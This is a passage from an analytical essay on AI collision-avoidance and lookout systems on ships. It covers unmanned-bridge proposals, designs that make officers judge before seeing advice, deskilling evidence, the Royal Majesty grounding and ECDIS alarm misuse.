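The recommendations were conventional too. The Branch recommended that both shipping companies remind their crews to follow the collision regulations and the watchkeeping standards. It also thought using the radio earlier could have helped, which matters here because nobody on an empty bridge would answer a call.

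### How a bridge could be empty some of the time

Engineers call the proposed arrangement a conditionally unattended bridge. Kalevi Tervo of the engineering company ABB worked on it in ECAMARIS, a research project led by the Finnish institute VTT. He points out that an automated system always works within a known range of conditions, whereas a person's limits are harder to define. MarineLink reports his view that an electronic lookout is most useful when little is changing, as in good weather on the open sea. These are also the hours when people get bored and the crew could most easily rest, an overlap Tervo calls the "automation sweet spot".

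To use the idea, a company has to turn "good weather" and "little traffic" into figures. It might require visibility of at least five miles, no land or charted danger within twenty, no more than two other vessels within twelve, and every sensor working. Before leaving the bridge, the officer would check these conditions and confirm who is on call. The system would then call that person if:

- any of the conditions no longer held, for example because of fog or a failed radar;
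- another vessel's CPA and TCPA fell below set limits;
- it detected something it could not identify, or its radar and AIS positions disagreed;
- another ship called by radio.

If the officer did not acknowledge the call, the system would go on to the master, as a watch alarm does now.

The hardest figure to choose is how early to call. The officer needs time to reach the bridge, time to understand the traffic and time for the manoeuvre to work. Suppose these take five, five and ten minutes, so that the call must come 20 minutes before the closest approach. For own ship at 15 knots, the distances are:

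| Other vessel | Closing speed | Distance at which the system must call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ship at 045° in the crossing encounter | 21.2 knots | 7.1 miles |
| A ship approaching head-on at 15 knots | 30 knots | 10 miles |
| A fishing boat lying still ahead | 15 knots | 5 miles |

Radar and AIS can usually detect a large ship at these distances, but they may miss a small wooden boat without AIS. If radar and camera first detect the boat at two miles, eight minutes remain, and the officer arrives with three left. Limiting the arrangement to light traffic does not solve this. An area with ten undetected boats could still qualify, because the system can count only the vessels it has detected.

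Supporters can answer that a tired lookout at four in the morning may not see an unlit boat at two miles either. The comparison is reasonable, but a person already on the bridge who does see it has eight minutes to act instead of three. The system could gain some time by slowing the ship as it calls, but a heavily loaded ship takes a long time to slow. Software that changes speed by itself is also doing more than keeping a lookout.

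Fishing boats are also hard to predict. After a 2024 collision off Scotland, MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* recommended that the tanker's manager learn more about how fishing vessels behave around the world and pass this on to its fleet. A trigger that assumes every vessel will hold its course and speed would be least reliable around such boats.

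### The Polaris study

Avikus's study of an unmanned bridge, announced on 16 June 2026, is the clearest attempt to put the idea into practice. Its partners are HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS. Their test case is an ore carrier that can carry about 325,000 tonnes and spends much of its working life on the open ocean.

The Maritime Executive describes how the partners divided the work. Polaris will use data from the ship's operation to decide when the bridge should be manned and when it can be unmanned, allowing for how long the crew take to respond. Avikus will set the technical requirements, and the shipbuilder will make any changes to the ship's design. ABS will assess the concept's safety and look for gaps between it and the rules. ABS's chief technology officer, Patrick Ryan, thinks the difficulty lies more in how the navigation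 system, the ship's design and the conditions interact than in any one system.

This was a design study at its launch, and no voyage with an empty bridge appears to have followed. Jaeho Kang, co-chief executive of Avikus, expects an unmanned bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. He may well be right, since an ocean-going ore carrier is close to the best case for an unmanned bridge. But response times measured in officers already awake on the bridge would be too short for officers asleep in a cabin. A ship this size also takes so long to turn and slow down that it needs more warning than the 20 minutes assumed above.

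### The lookout's unwritten work

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires a proper lookout, so the owner of any such ship would have to persuade the flag state that cameras, microphones and an officer on call amount to one.

Even with a flag state's permission, part of the lookout's work would be hard to replace. Tervo, who develops these systems, says that lookouts step in for a preoccupied officer and may also decide for themselves that other information is worth passing on. Regulators want automation to perform at least as well as a person, but he thinks this test loses its meaning for a single function because people and machines work so differently.

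Little unwritten work usually comes up on a quiet night, but some of it is serious. A lookout may smell smoke, hear cargo shifting or see a distress flare from a lifeboat that carries no AIS. Makers can add a smoke detector and train a camera system to recognise flares, but they can prepare the system only for events that someone has thought of in advance.

An empty bridge also means that nobody can check the screen against what is visible outside. Bensalhia cites a warning by Anusha Guru of the Observer Research Foundation that attackers could manipulate the data used to train AI models for maritime surveillance. A simpler attack, such as a false AIS signal, would also be dangerous.

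An empty bridge also affects other vessels. In September 2025 a crew boat called Iceni Legend collided with X18, an uncrewed survey craft less than five metres long, in an offshore wind farm. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says the investigators considered, among other matters, the ability of both vessels to see and communicate with each other. An ore carrier is much easier to see than X18, but the skipper of a small boat in its path would still need someone to answer the radio.

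### Fewer watches or fewer officers?

The safety case assumes that officers will rest during the hours saved. The owner may prefer to save on wages instead, and reducing labour hours is part of the unmanned bridge's commercial appeal.

Suppose three officers each stand eight hours of watch a day. If the bridge can be empty for ten hours a day, the remaining fourteen come to four hours and forty minutes each, and the officers would be far better rested. If the company then removes one officer, the other two stand seven hours each, nearly as much as before, and are also on call during the ten hours when the bridge is empty. A person who may have to run to the bridge at any moment does not sleep well, so most of the benefit would be gone. A flag state that permits an unattended bridge could prevent this by requiring the ship to keep the same number of officers.

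The ships with the most tired officers would gain least from an electronic lookout for the open ocean, because small coastal ships with only two watchkeepers spend little time in empty water. McFarlane also blames the fatigue on very tight schedules, with ships often in port for less than 24 hours while the captain deals with customs, immigration and cargo paperwork. The lookout would change neither the schedules nor the paperwork.

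For such ships, a second person on the bridge is the more direct remedy. A dedicated lookout on Solong would have had the tanker in view for up to 19 minutes, and a lookout with no other duties can speak up when the officer stops paying attention. Supporters of automation can object that lookouts get bored too, and that two people may distract each other. The visit by the chief engineer and the cook gives some support to this objection, but neither of them had the job of looking out.

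A second person costs wages on every voyage, so owners are tempted to do without one. But the rules already provide for lookouts, and a company could assign one now without waiting up to ten years for IMO to act. In coastal waters, where Solong and Verity collided with other ships, a lookout backed by an electronic system looks safer than an officer on call. The case for an officer on call is better in mid-ocean, if the crew stays the same size and sea trials show that the system detects small boats early enough.

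## View four: the system should exercise the officer's own judgement

Supporters of a fourth view want the system to give officers practice in using their own judgement. The officer assesses the traffic first, and the system then helps to test that assessment. Officers learn through practice to work out who must give way and which turn will be safe, and they do this less often when software keeps the watch or plans the manoeuvre. An officer called from a cabin must still do it within a few minutes.

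### Checking advice takes the skill that the advice replaces

Suppose the false AIS signal leads the system to recommend holding course in the crossing encounter. To reject that advice, the officer has to notice that the other ship's compass bearing stays at 045°, know that this means a collision, see that own ship must give way, and choose a turn. These steps are the whole job of avoiding a collision, so an officer who can no longer do them cannot check the system, even with a clear display and a firm legal right to overrule it.

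Experienced officers at least learned the job before the software arrived. A cadet who goes to sea in 2026 may almost always see a recommended turn on the screen when meeting a crossing ship. Fifteen years later, that cadet may be the master a junior officer calls when the software's advice makes no sense.

AI advice may also weaken an officer's sense of doubt. Officers who are unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is one, and they must call the master when in doubt, but both duties depend on noticing the doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought advice less and admitted uncertainty somewhat more, so they had not lost the ability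 to do so. An officer has stronger reasons than a small payment to be careful, but the effect is still worrying because officers are often right to be unsure.

### How a system can make the officer think first

The most direct method is to withhold the recommendation until the officer has committed to an assessment. The system sounds its alert and marks the ship at 045°, but does not suggest a manoeuvre. The officer enters an intended manoeuvre, such as a 30° turn to starboard, and only then sees the system's recommendation. Researchers at Chalmers made navigators plan first in this way, but here the software would require it.

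Another method is for the system to display questions about the officer's plan without offering one of its own. After the officer enters the 30° turn, the screen might show a question about what will happen if the other ship halves its speed. An officer who has worked out how much closer the ships would then pass will watch the other ship's speed during the turn. The software needs only a list of the usual ways such plans fail, and doesn't have to work out the right manoeuvre.

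The display can also prompt the officer to consider what evidence would contradict its conclusion. The false AIS signal gives a CPA of one mile when the real one is zero. If the other ship were going to pass a mile away, its bearing would change by about four degrees over the next five minutes. If the bearing stays at 045°, the displayed CPA is wrong. An officer who knows this figure can test the system with a compass in five minutes, and has seventeen minutes to do so.

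A company can also replay voyages. An officer who turned at three miles would see that the same turn at six miles would have doubled the passing distance. Replays take no time away from the watch, but they help only with later encounters.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, would drop the recommendation altogether. He objects that designs that only delay the recommendation still explain just the machine's choice and don't help with other options. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the system gives evidence for and against each option the person considers. An officer considering slowing down would see the predicted passing distance and how long a loaded ship takes to lose speed, and could then ask for similar evidence about a turn.

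### What happened when people had to answer first

Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. In an early test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people recruited online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Each person used two of several designs. Some designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

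| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Forcing also brought no overall gain over explanations, so people with forcing must have done worse than those with explanations when the AI was right. The averages imply that they answered roughly 67% of those questions correctly, against 72% with explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

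On a bridge, an officer who rejects a good recommendation will usually choose another safe turn, but one who accepts a bad recommendation may hit a ship. This difference favours forcing. However, a system good enough to sell should be wrong far less often than one time in four, so officers would answer many questions for each error they caught.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best stopped them from following wrong advice. On average, people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

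### Later tests, including one with airline pilots

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about an AI's plan, which is closer to what a bridge system might ask. In the main experiment, 214 people judged AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would change if a step were different, some did both and some did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often, but neither group differed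 significantly from people who got no questions. In a model that adjusted for differences between individuals and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgements than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a shipping company that chose prompts by officers' preferences could easily choose badly.

Tests of Miller's idea have also produced conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), showing evidence without a recommendation improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, although people made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants saw evidence only on request and engaged with it little, which suggests that officers should not have to press a button to see the radar check.

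The test most relevant to ships is in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 airline pilots chose where to divert in simulated flights. Eight pilots had no AI and eight received only recommendations. Another eight saw only hints about problems at nearby airports, which appeared even during normal flight, and the last eight had both. In one scenario, the system favoured Hanover without taking into account that the airport was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover, as did four with hints alone, three with both and one with no AI.

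Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. Still, both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. The hints also influenced pilots, because the system marked slightly wet runways in red and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. The colours on a bridge display can steer the officer in the same way, even if it shows no recommendation.

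### Friction and the duty to judge

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give a moral argument for making officers think. They distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at the evidence against it, from a strong form, in which the person sees that evidence and follows the system anyway. An officer who never takes a bearing shows the weak form, while one who sees a steady bearing but holds course because the system has always been right shows the strong form.

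They argue that the strong form defeats the purpose of having a person there. Organisations keep people in charge of dangerous decisions so that somebody weighs the facts of each case. The fact that the system is usually right is a reason to trust it in general, but it does not explain why a particular ship on a particular bearing will pass clear.

Jovchevski and his co-authors accept that it is sensible to defer to a system on tasks where it clearly outperforms people and they cannot verify its output in a reasonable time. That exception would not excuse the officer who ignored a compass bearing, because a bearing is easy to verify.

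Their remedy is "epistemic friction", which means deliberately making it harder to accept an output without thinking. A "reflection machine" asks the user questions, and a "defeater" displays a reason to doubt the output. On a bridge, one defeater might be a notice that a track relies on AIS alone. A stronger one would show evidence for a different conclusion, such as a radar echo on a steady bearing.

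Forming a judgement first doesn't guarantee that a person will keep it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. In 67 of them, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, and 38 of those changes made the estimate worse. A bridge system that makes officers commit first could therefore also ask those who change their minds what new evidence persuaded them.

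Jovchevski and colleagues concede that friction suits only tasks with some time to spare, that people may start answering prompts as a formality, and that too many defeaters could overload the user. They think people are less likely to defer blindly to questions than to recommendations, because questions assert no facts. That argument is only partly convincing on a bridge, because a question about one ship draws attention away from another. They also suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to prevent routine answers, but an officer in the middle of an encounter has no time to answer them.

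### Practice away from the encounter

Training can exercise officers' judgement without taking time from a watch. *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (Tsipursky, November 2026) proposes an exercise in which an AI watchkeeping assistant gives a reassuring summary of the traffic and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee must explain the discrepancy before deciding which advice to trust. The instructor checks whether the trainee can state what the summary claims, identify observations that would confirm or contradict it, name what is still unknown, and say when to refer the matter to the officer or master in charge.

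In the false AIS signal case, the summary would show the ship at 045° passing a mile clear, and the instructor would report that its bearing has not changed for five minutes. A good trainee would answer that the claim is the passing distance, that the radar echo can test it, that nobody yet knows why the summary and the bearing are inconsistent, and that the master should be told now.

Tsipursky presents the exercise as hypothetical and reports no results. If the summary were wrong every time, trainees would soon learn to reject it, which takes no more judgement than accepting it, so instructors should include cases where the lookout is mistaken and the system is right.

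Seaspan has tried another kind of practice, coaching captains with data from Orca AI. According to The Maritime Executive, a team then led by Torsten Pedersen analysed how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure. The team gave captains feedback, recognised exceptional performance and discussed risky patterns with local pilots. Used this way, the software provides a record for reviewing people's decisions instead of making the decisions for them.

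The article reports "immediate safety improvements" but gives no figure for them, and the account comes from the manager who ran the programme. Its only number, 100 ships, shows only how widely Seaspan installed the system. The Lloyd's Register trial is a more independent source, but it measured how well Orca AI's system detects vessels, not whether coaching helps captains. To show that coaching helps, someone outside the company would have to compare close passes per port call before and after it, and do the same for ships without coaching over the same months. The second group is needed because captains coached after a bad run might have improved anyway.

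Torsten Pedersen also says the technology brings no benefit with crews who are happy just to be on board. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people who enjoy thinking gain more from cognitive forcing. This is awkward for the fourth view, because the officers who most need practice may gain the least from it.

### Do officers lose the skill?

For bridge officers, the case for this view rests on opinion and on evidence from other professions. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports that survey respondents feared junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, but the survey did not measure skill.

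Colonoscopy is a useful comparison because a doctor searches a video image for small growths much as a lookout searches the sea for small craft. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a study that compared doctors' unassisted examinations before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this result. The study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

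A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before the period with AI, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. The before and after rates did not differ significantly once adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better later results among trainees who had learned with AI, but their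 study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

Studies of reasoning are less reassuring than these studies of detection. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment with 52 novice programmers in which those with AI understood code less well and were worse at finding faults, especially if they used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. How much reasoning they had done themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also concludes that the effect depends on how people use the AI, and reports that users left less of their thinking to the assistant when feedback made them reflect on it.

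Beginners who let an AI do their reasoning therefore probably learn less, but it is still unclear whether experienced people lose skills they already have, so the case for judgement first is strongest for cadets and junior officers. A company could reasonably have them keep some watches without recommendations even before anyone has measured how much learning is lost at sea.

### Time and the off switch

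The practical objection is that friction takes time and that crews will switch it off. During a 30-second delay, the ships in the crossing encounter get about 330 metres closer, which matters little when they are six miles apart. But if the system first detects the other ship at two miles, less than six minutes remain and the officer needs help at once. The system could withhold its advice only when the TCPA is above, say, twelve minutes. An officer who dislikes the questions could then avoid them by waiting, so the company would have to review encounters in which the officer acted late.

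The pilots' experience suggests that officers can do some of their thinking earlier. When a passenger fell ill, five of the eight pilots who had only hints used a plan they had prepared in normal flight. After an engine failure, this group chose an airport 99 seconds sooner on average than pilots with no AI. An officer could similarly note, while traffic is light, which side of the route has room for a turn. But such plans go out of date. The pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess their options.

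Stopping crews from disabling the questions or answering them carelessly is harder. Solong's master routinely sailed without a watch alarm that required only the press of a button. Suppose forty vessels trigger a question during a watch in a busy strait, and each answer takes twenty seconds. The officer would spend more than thirteen minutes answering, and well before the end would probably enter whatever clears the screen. A company can lock the feature on, but that doesn't ensure officers think about their answers.

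The system should therefore question the officer on the bridge only rarely, in encounters where own ship may have to manoeuvre and the officer has time to think. Drills and replays are the safer place to start, because a design mistake there only wastes time, whereas a badly designed prompt on the bridge can keep useful advice from an officer who needs it.

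## Do officers follow advice that is wrong?

All four views rely on someone noticing when the system is wrong. Ships have carried automated navigation for more than thirty years, and accident reports show how officers can miss an error for hours. The reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates a voyage on which an officer spots and corrects the error. Experiments can measure how often errors are missed, but the ones described below used students playing a simplified game.

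### The grounding of Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather, it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles further east, in the traffic lanes to Boston. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage from the ship's records and the officers' testimony.

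The ship's autopilot took positions from a GPS receiver, steered along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current. It also drew the ship on a map on the radar screen. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at 13:11. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind, which was slowly pushing the ship to the west-south-west.

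The receiver gave little sign of the change. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. It had an output for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed other equipment would check for this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map showed the ship exactly on its route.

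Another alarm, which should have revealed the error, did not sound. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the map as well. The bridge also had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses transmitters ashore and is independent of GPS. It showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the ship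 was probably about 15 miles off its route by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

One early comparison might not have helped, because the drift was only about half a mile an hour (17 miles in 33 hours) and the navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. By the next morning, the difference would have been obvious. The echo sounder, which measures water depth, could also have warned the crew. They normally set its alarm to three metres under the keel, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting. At three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

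In the last four hours, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship.

| Time | Evidence | What the officer did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears where the first buoy of the traffic lanes should be. It is probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from that one | The chief officer cannot see it in the glare of the sunset, but tells the master that the ship has passed the lane buoy |
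| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights to port. The red lights are on radio towers on Nantucket, too far away to be seen normally from the lanes | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing more |
| About 21:45 | The next lane buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report, and the ship sails on through it |
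| 22:20 | The ship swerves | The second officer takes over the steering by hand, five minutes before the ship grounds |

The second officer later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The radar would have shown Nantucket at its twelve-mile range, but he had reduced the range to six. The NTSB wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

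The crew's experience of earlier faults also misled them. The GPS had often failed for a few minutes at a time, and these failures usually set off the position alarm and made the map jump about. The officers had learned to expect these signs, so when the alarm stayed silent they had no reason to suspect a fault. The NTSB calls this habit of relying on a backup warning instead of reading the main indicator "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. An officer could come to rely on an AI lookout's alerts in the same way.

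STN Atlas changed its software after the accident, and a modern ECDIS warns the officer when it loses the satellite signal. A false signal is harder to catch because the receiver still has a signal, so it doesn't trigger this warning.

### Why officers silence their alarms

More than twenty years after Royal Majesty, Britain's MAIB and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) studied how officers use ECDIS, following a series of groundings on ships that navigated mainly by it. For the *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), investigators interviewed 155 users and observed watches on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018.

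Users agreed that ECDIS made navigation safer by showing the ship's position continuously, but they were much less happy with its alarms. The most important alarm depends on the safety contour, a depth line that separates water that is safe for the ship from water that isn't. According to ADMIRALTY's guidance for navigators (2026), ECDIS sounds this alarm when the ship's projected path crosses the line. Electronic charts often have too few depth lines to place the boundary accurately, so ECDIS can sound the alarm in water that is deep enough. These unnecessary alarms are most frequent in narrow channels, where the bridge team is busiest and already watching the buoys.

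To deal with the noise, some officers left the alarm limits unset, some muted the alarms, and some physically disabled the sounder when the software wouldn't let them mute it. Others acknowledged each alarm without finding out what had caused it. In a joint statement accompanying DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies wrote that false alarms had eroded confidence and that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts. The full report, DMAIB's *ECDIS Application and Usability*, also cites a 2019 survey in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Among third officers, usually the most junior on the bridge, 60% agreed.

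The investigators found it harder to understand why officers also turn off alarms in coastal and open waters, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer may need one. One possible explanation, suggested by Royal Majesty's echo sounder, is that officers turn off an alarm in harbour and forget to turn it on again, and nothing on the bridge sounds to remind them.

The grounding of the bulk carrier CSL Thames off Scotland in 2011 is relevant to collision-avoidance advice because it followed a turn to avoid another vessel. The officer of the watch made the turn without looking at the ECDIS and headed towards shallow water. According to *The use of ECDIS Alarms*, by the marine insurer West P&I, somebody had disconnected the audible alarm, and the officers didn't know they should have heard one.

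Although officers distrusted the alarms, many trusted the display too much. Some took the CPA calculated from AIS data at face value, and one cruise-ship officer said that "probably everyone uses AIS more than they should". On the ship with the false AIS signal, trusting the calculated CPA would lead to a collision. Officers who checked satellite positions by hand seldom found a discrepancy, so some thought the checks did more harm than good. DMAIB notes that only users who had experienced chart errors or false positions fully appreciated why they should check. Few officers had formal training in recognising a malfunction, and masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS for a drill.

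These are interviews and observations, so they cannot measure the share of wrong positions that officers act on. They are also eight years old, but *From Paper to Digital*, a later survey of 154 active seafarers, still reports inconsistent use of safety settings and insufficient training. The findings are especially concerning for the third view, because officers may well silence an electronic lookout that wakes them for every harmless yacht.

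### Students and an imperfect adviser

Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, tested how people respond when a collision-avoidance aid is sometimes wrong. In the first of two experiments, the aid recommended the turn that would leave the most space between the ships. In the second, its recommendations also took into account efficiency and the collision rules.

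People relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the collision rules, even when it left less space between the ships. Their self-rated trust in the aid was a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that participants in this earlier work followed 85% of the wrong recommendations. They give its overall compliance rate as 71% in one place and 66% in another, so any comparison with their own experiments has to be rough.

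In the first of those experiments, 72 psychology students played a similar game online for about 45 minutes. Each student steered one of two ships through 40 short scenarios, of which 32 required a turn. After 16 seconds, the aid recommended a direction, and the student had eight seconds to turn 15 or 30 degrees to either side, but could not change speed. A score after each scenario combined passing distance, efficiency and obedience to the rules. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred. It recommended the right direction for 28 of the 32 turns and the opposite direction for the other four.

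Officers followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rejected quite a lot of advice, but were hardly more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

The direction of the turn made more difference. When the aid was right, students followed 82% of its recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. They had learned that a ship should normally pass behind the other, which here meant turning right. The game still counted some left turns as correct because they gave extra distance. Rule 15 discourages crossing ahead, so some of the students' rejections of this "good" advice would have been right on a real bridge.

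Wrong advice also did little harm in the game. On average, the ships passed about as far apart after wrong recommendations as after right ones. Many of the wrong recommendations were probably second-best rather than dangerous, which gave students less reason to look for them.

The correlation between how much students said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the differences in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20). A shipping company that asks its officers whether they trust a system will therefore learn little about how often they follow it. The company would learn more by comparing the system's recommendations with what the officers did.

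### When is a veto worth having?

The table applies the students' compliance rates to 1,000 turn recommendations to estimate how much the right to reject advice helped them.

| | Student follows the advice | Student rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (875) | 630 | 245 |
| Advice is wrong (125) | 85 | 40 |

Assume that rejecting the advice means turning the other way. The students then make a good choice when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so the share of good choices is

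0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 = 0.67.

Someone who always followed the aid would be right 87.5% of the time. For every thousand recommendations, the students corrected 40 mistakes by using their veto but introduced 245 new ones.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. If B is the harm from following bad advice and G is the harm from rejecting good advice, the veto reduces total harm when 40 × B is greater than 245 × G. Following bad advice therefore has to be more than about six times as harmful as rejecting good advice for the veto to help.

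At sea, the ratio could easily be higher than six, because an officer who rejects good advice can usually find another safe manoeuvre. This supports the first view, in which the officer decides, because even a veto that officers sometimes use badly can be worth keeping. But an officer who rejects a good turn and holds course can also cause a collision, and then G is as large as B. The veto's value therefore depends heavily on whether the officer has a sound alternative in mind, which the fourth view is meant to make more likely.

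The veto is harder to justify with a more reliable system if people don't change how they use the veto. Suppose the advice is wrong only once in a hundred times and officers reject it at the students' rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject 277 good ones and about three bad ones. The veto would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did some 87 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. To bring that ratio back to about six, officers would have to reject no more than 2% of the good advice while still catching a third of the bad. They would probably reject less advice from a better system, but they might also catch fewer of its errors.

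Officers can veto advice more accurately by checking it against independent evidence than by being generally suspicious of it. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a compass bearing let them catch 90% of the wrong advice while rejecting only 2% of the right advice. They would then make a good choice 97% of the time with the students' aid, compared with 87.5% if they always followed it. The students had eight seconds and a simple picture of two ships, while an officer in the crossing encounter has a compass, a radar, a window and up to seventeen minutes.

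Officers also have a disadvantage, because they may get fewer reminders than the students did that the aid makes mistakes. The students received a score after each decision, and about one in eight of the turn recommendations they saw was wrong. An officer may go months without seeing an error, and may never learn of one if the other ship turns in time. In a second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, where the aid was wrong more often, students did follow wrong advice significantly less often than right advice. The first experiment also had no group without the aid, so it can't show whether students with a veto did better or worse than they would have done alone.

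A more direct test would give licensed officers advice that is nearly always right and then, without warning, is wrong. The studies of mariners described earlier did not do this, and the simulator test with airline pilots, which came closer, was very small. Realistic error rates also make such tests slow. If a system is wrong once in 200 encounters and an officer can complete ten a day in a simulator, each officer will meet an error about once every twenty days. Researchers can save time by making errors more common, but the participants are then likely to be more careful than officers at sea.

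### Is "complacency" the right word?

Royal Majesty's officers made two kinds of mistake. For more than a day, they read positions from the GPS every hour and missed the letters "DR" on the same screen. This was automation complacency, because they had stopped checking a receiver that had worked well for more than three years. In the last two hours, the second officer showed automation bias. Two lookouts had told him what they could see, and an expected buoy had not appeared, but he went by the map. A GPS alarm that kept sounding until somebody silenced it would probably have prevented the first mistake. It is less clear what would have prevented the second, since the officer already had the lookouts' reports.

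Relying on a system can be reasonable, and nobody can check everything. Pharmer and colleagues borrow the word "eutactic" from the researcher Neville Moray for a person who overrides a mostly reliable system when it is wrong and otherwise leaves it alone. How much that person needs to check depends on how often the system fails, how serious a failure would be and how much work each check takes.

Suppose a failure like Royal Majesty's happens on one voyage in a thousand and costs $7 million, an expected loss of $7,000 per voyage. Comparing GPS with Loran-C once an hour, at a minute each time, takes about forty minutes on the 41-hour trip from Bermuda to Boston, so the checks are clearly worthwhile for the company. But an officer who makes them finds nothing wrong on 999 voyages out of a thousand, and skipping them soon feels sensible. The ECDIS users who saw no point in checking positions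 by hand were in the same situation.

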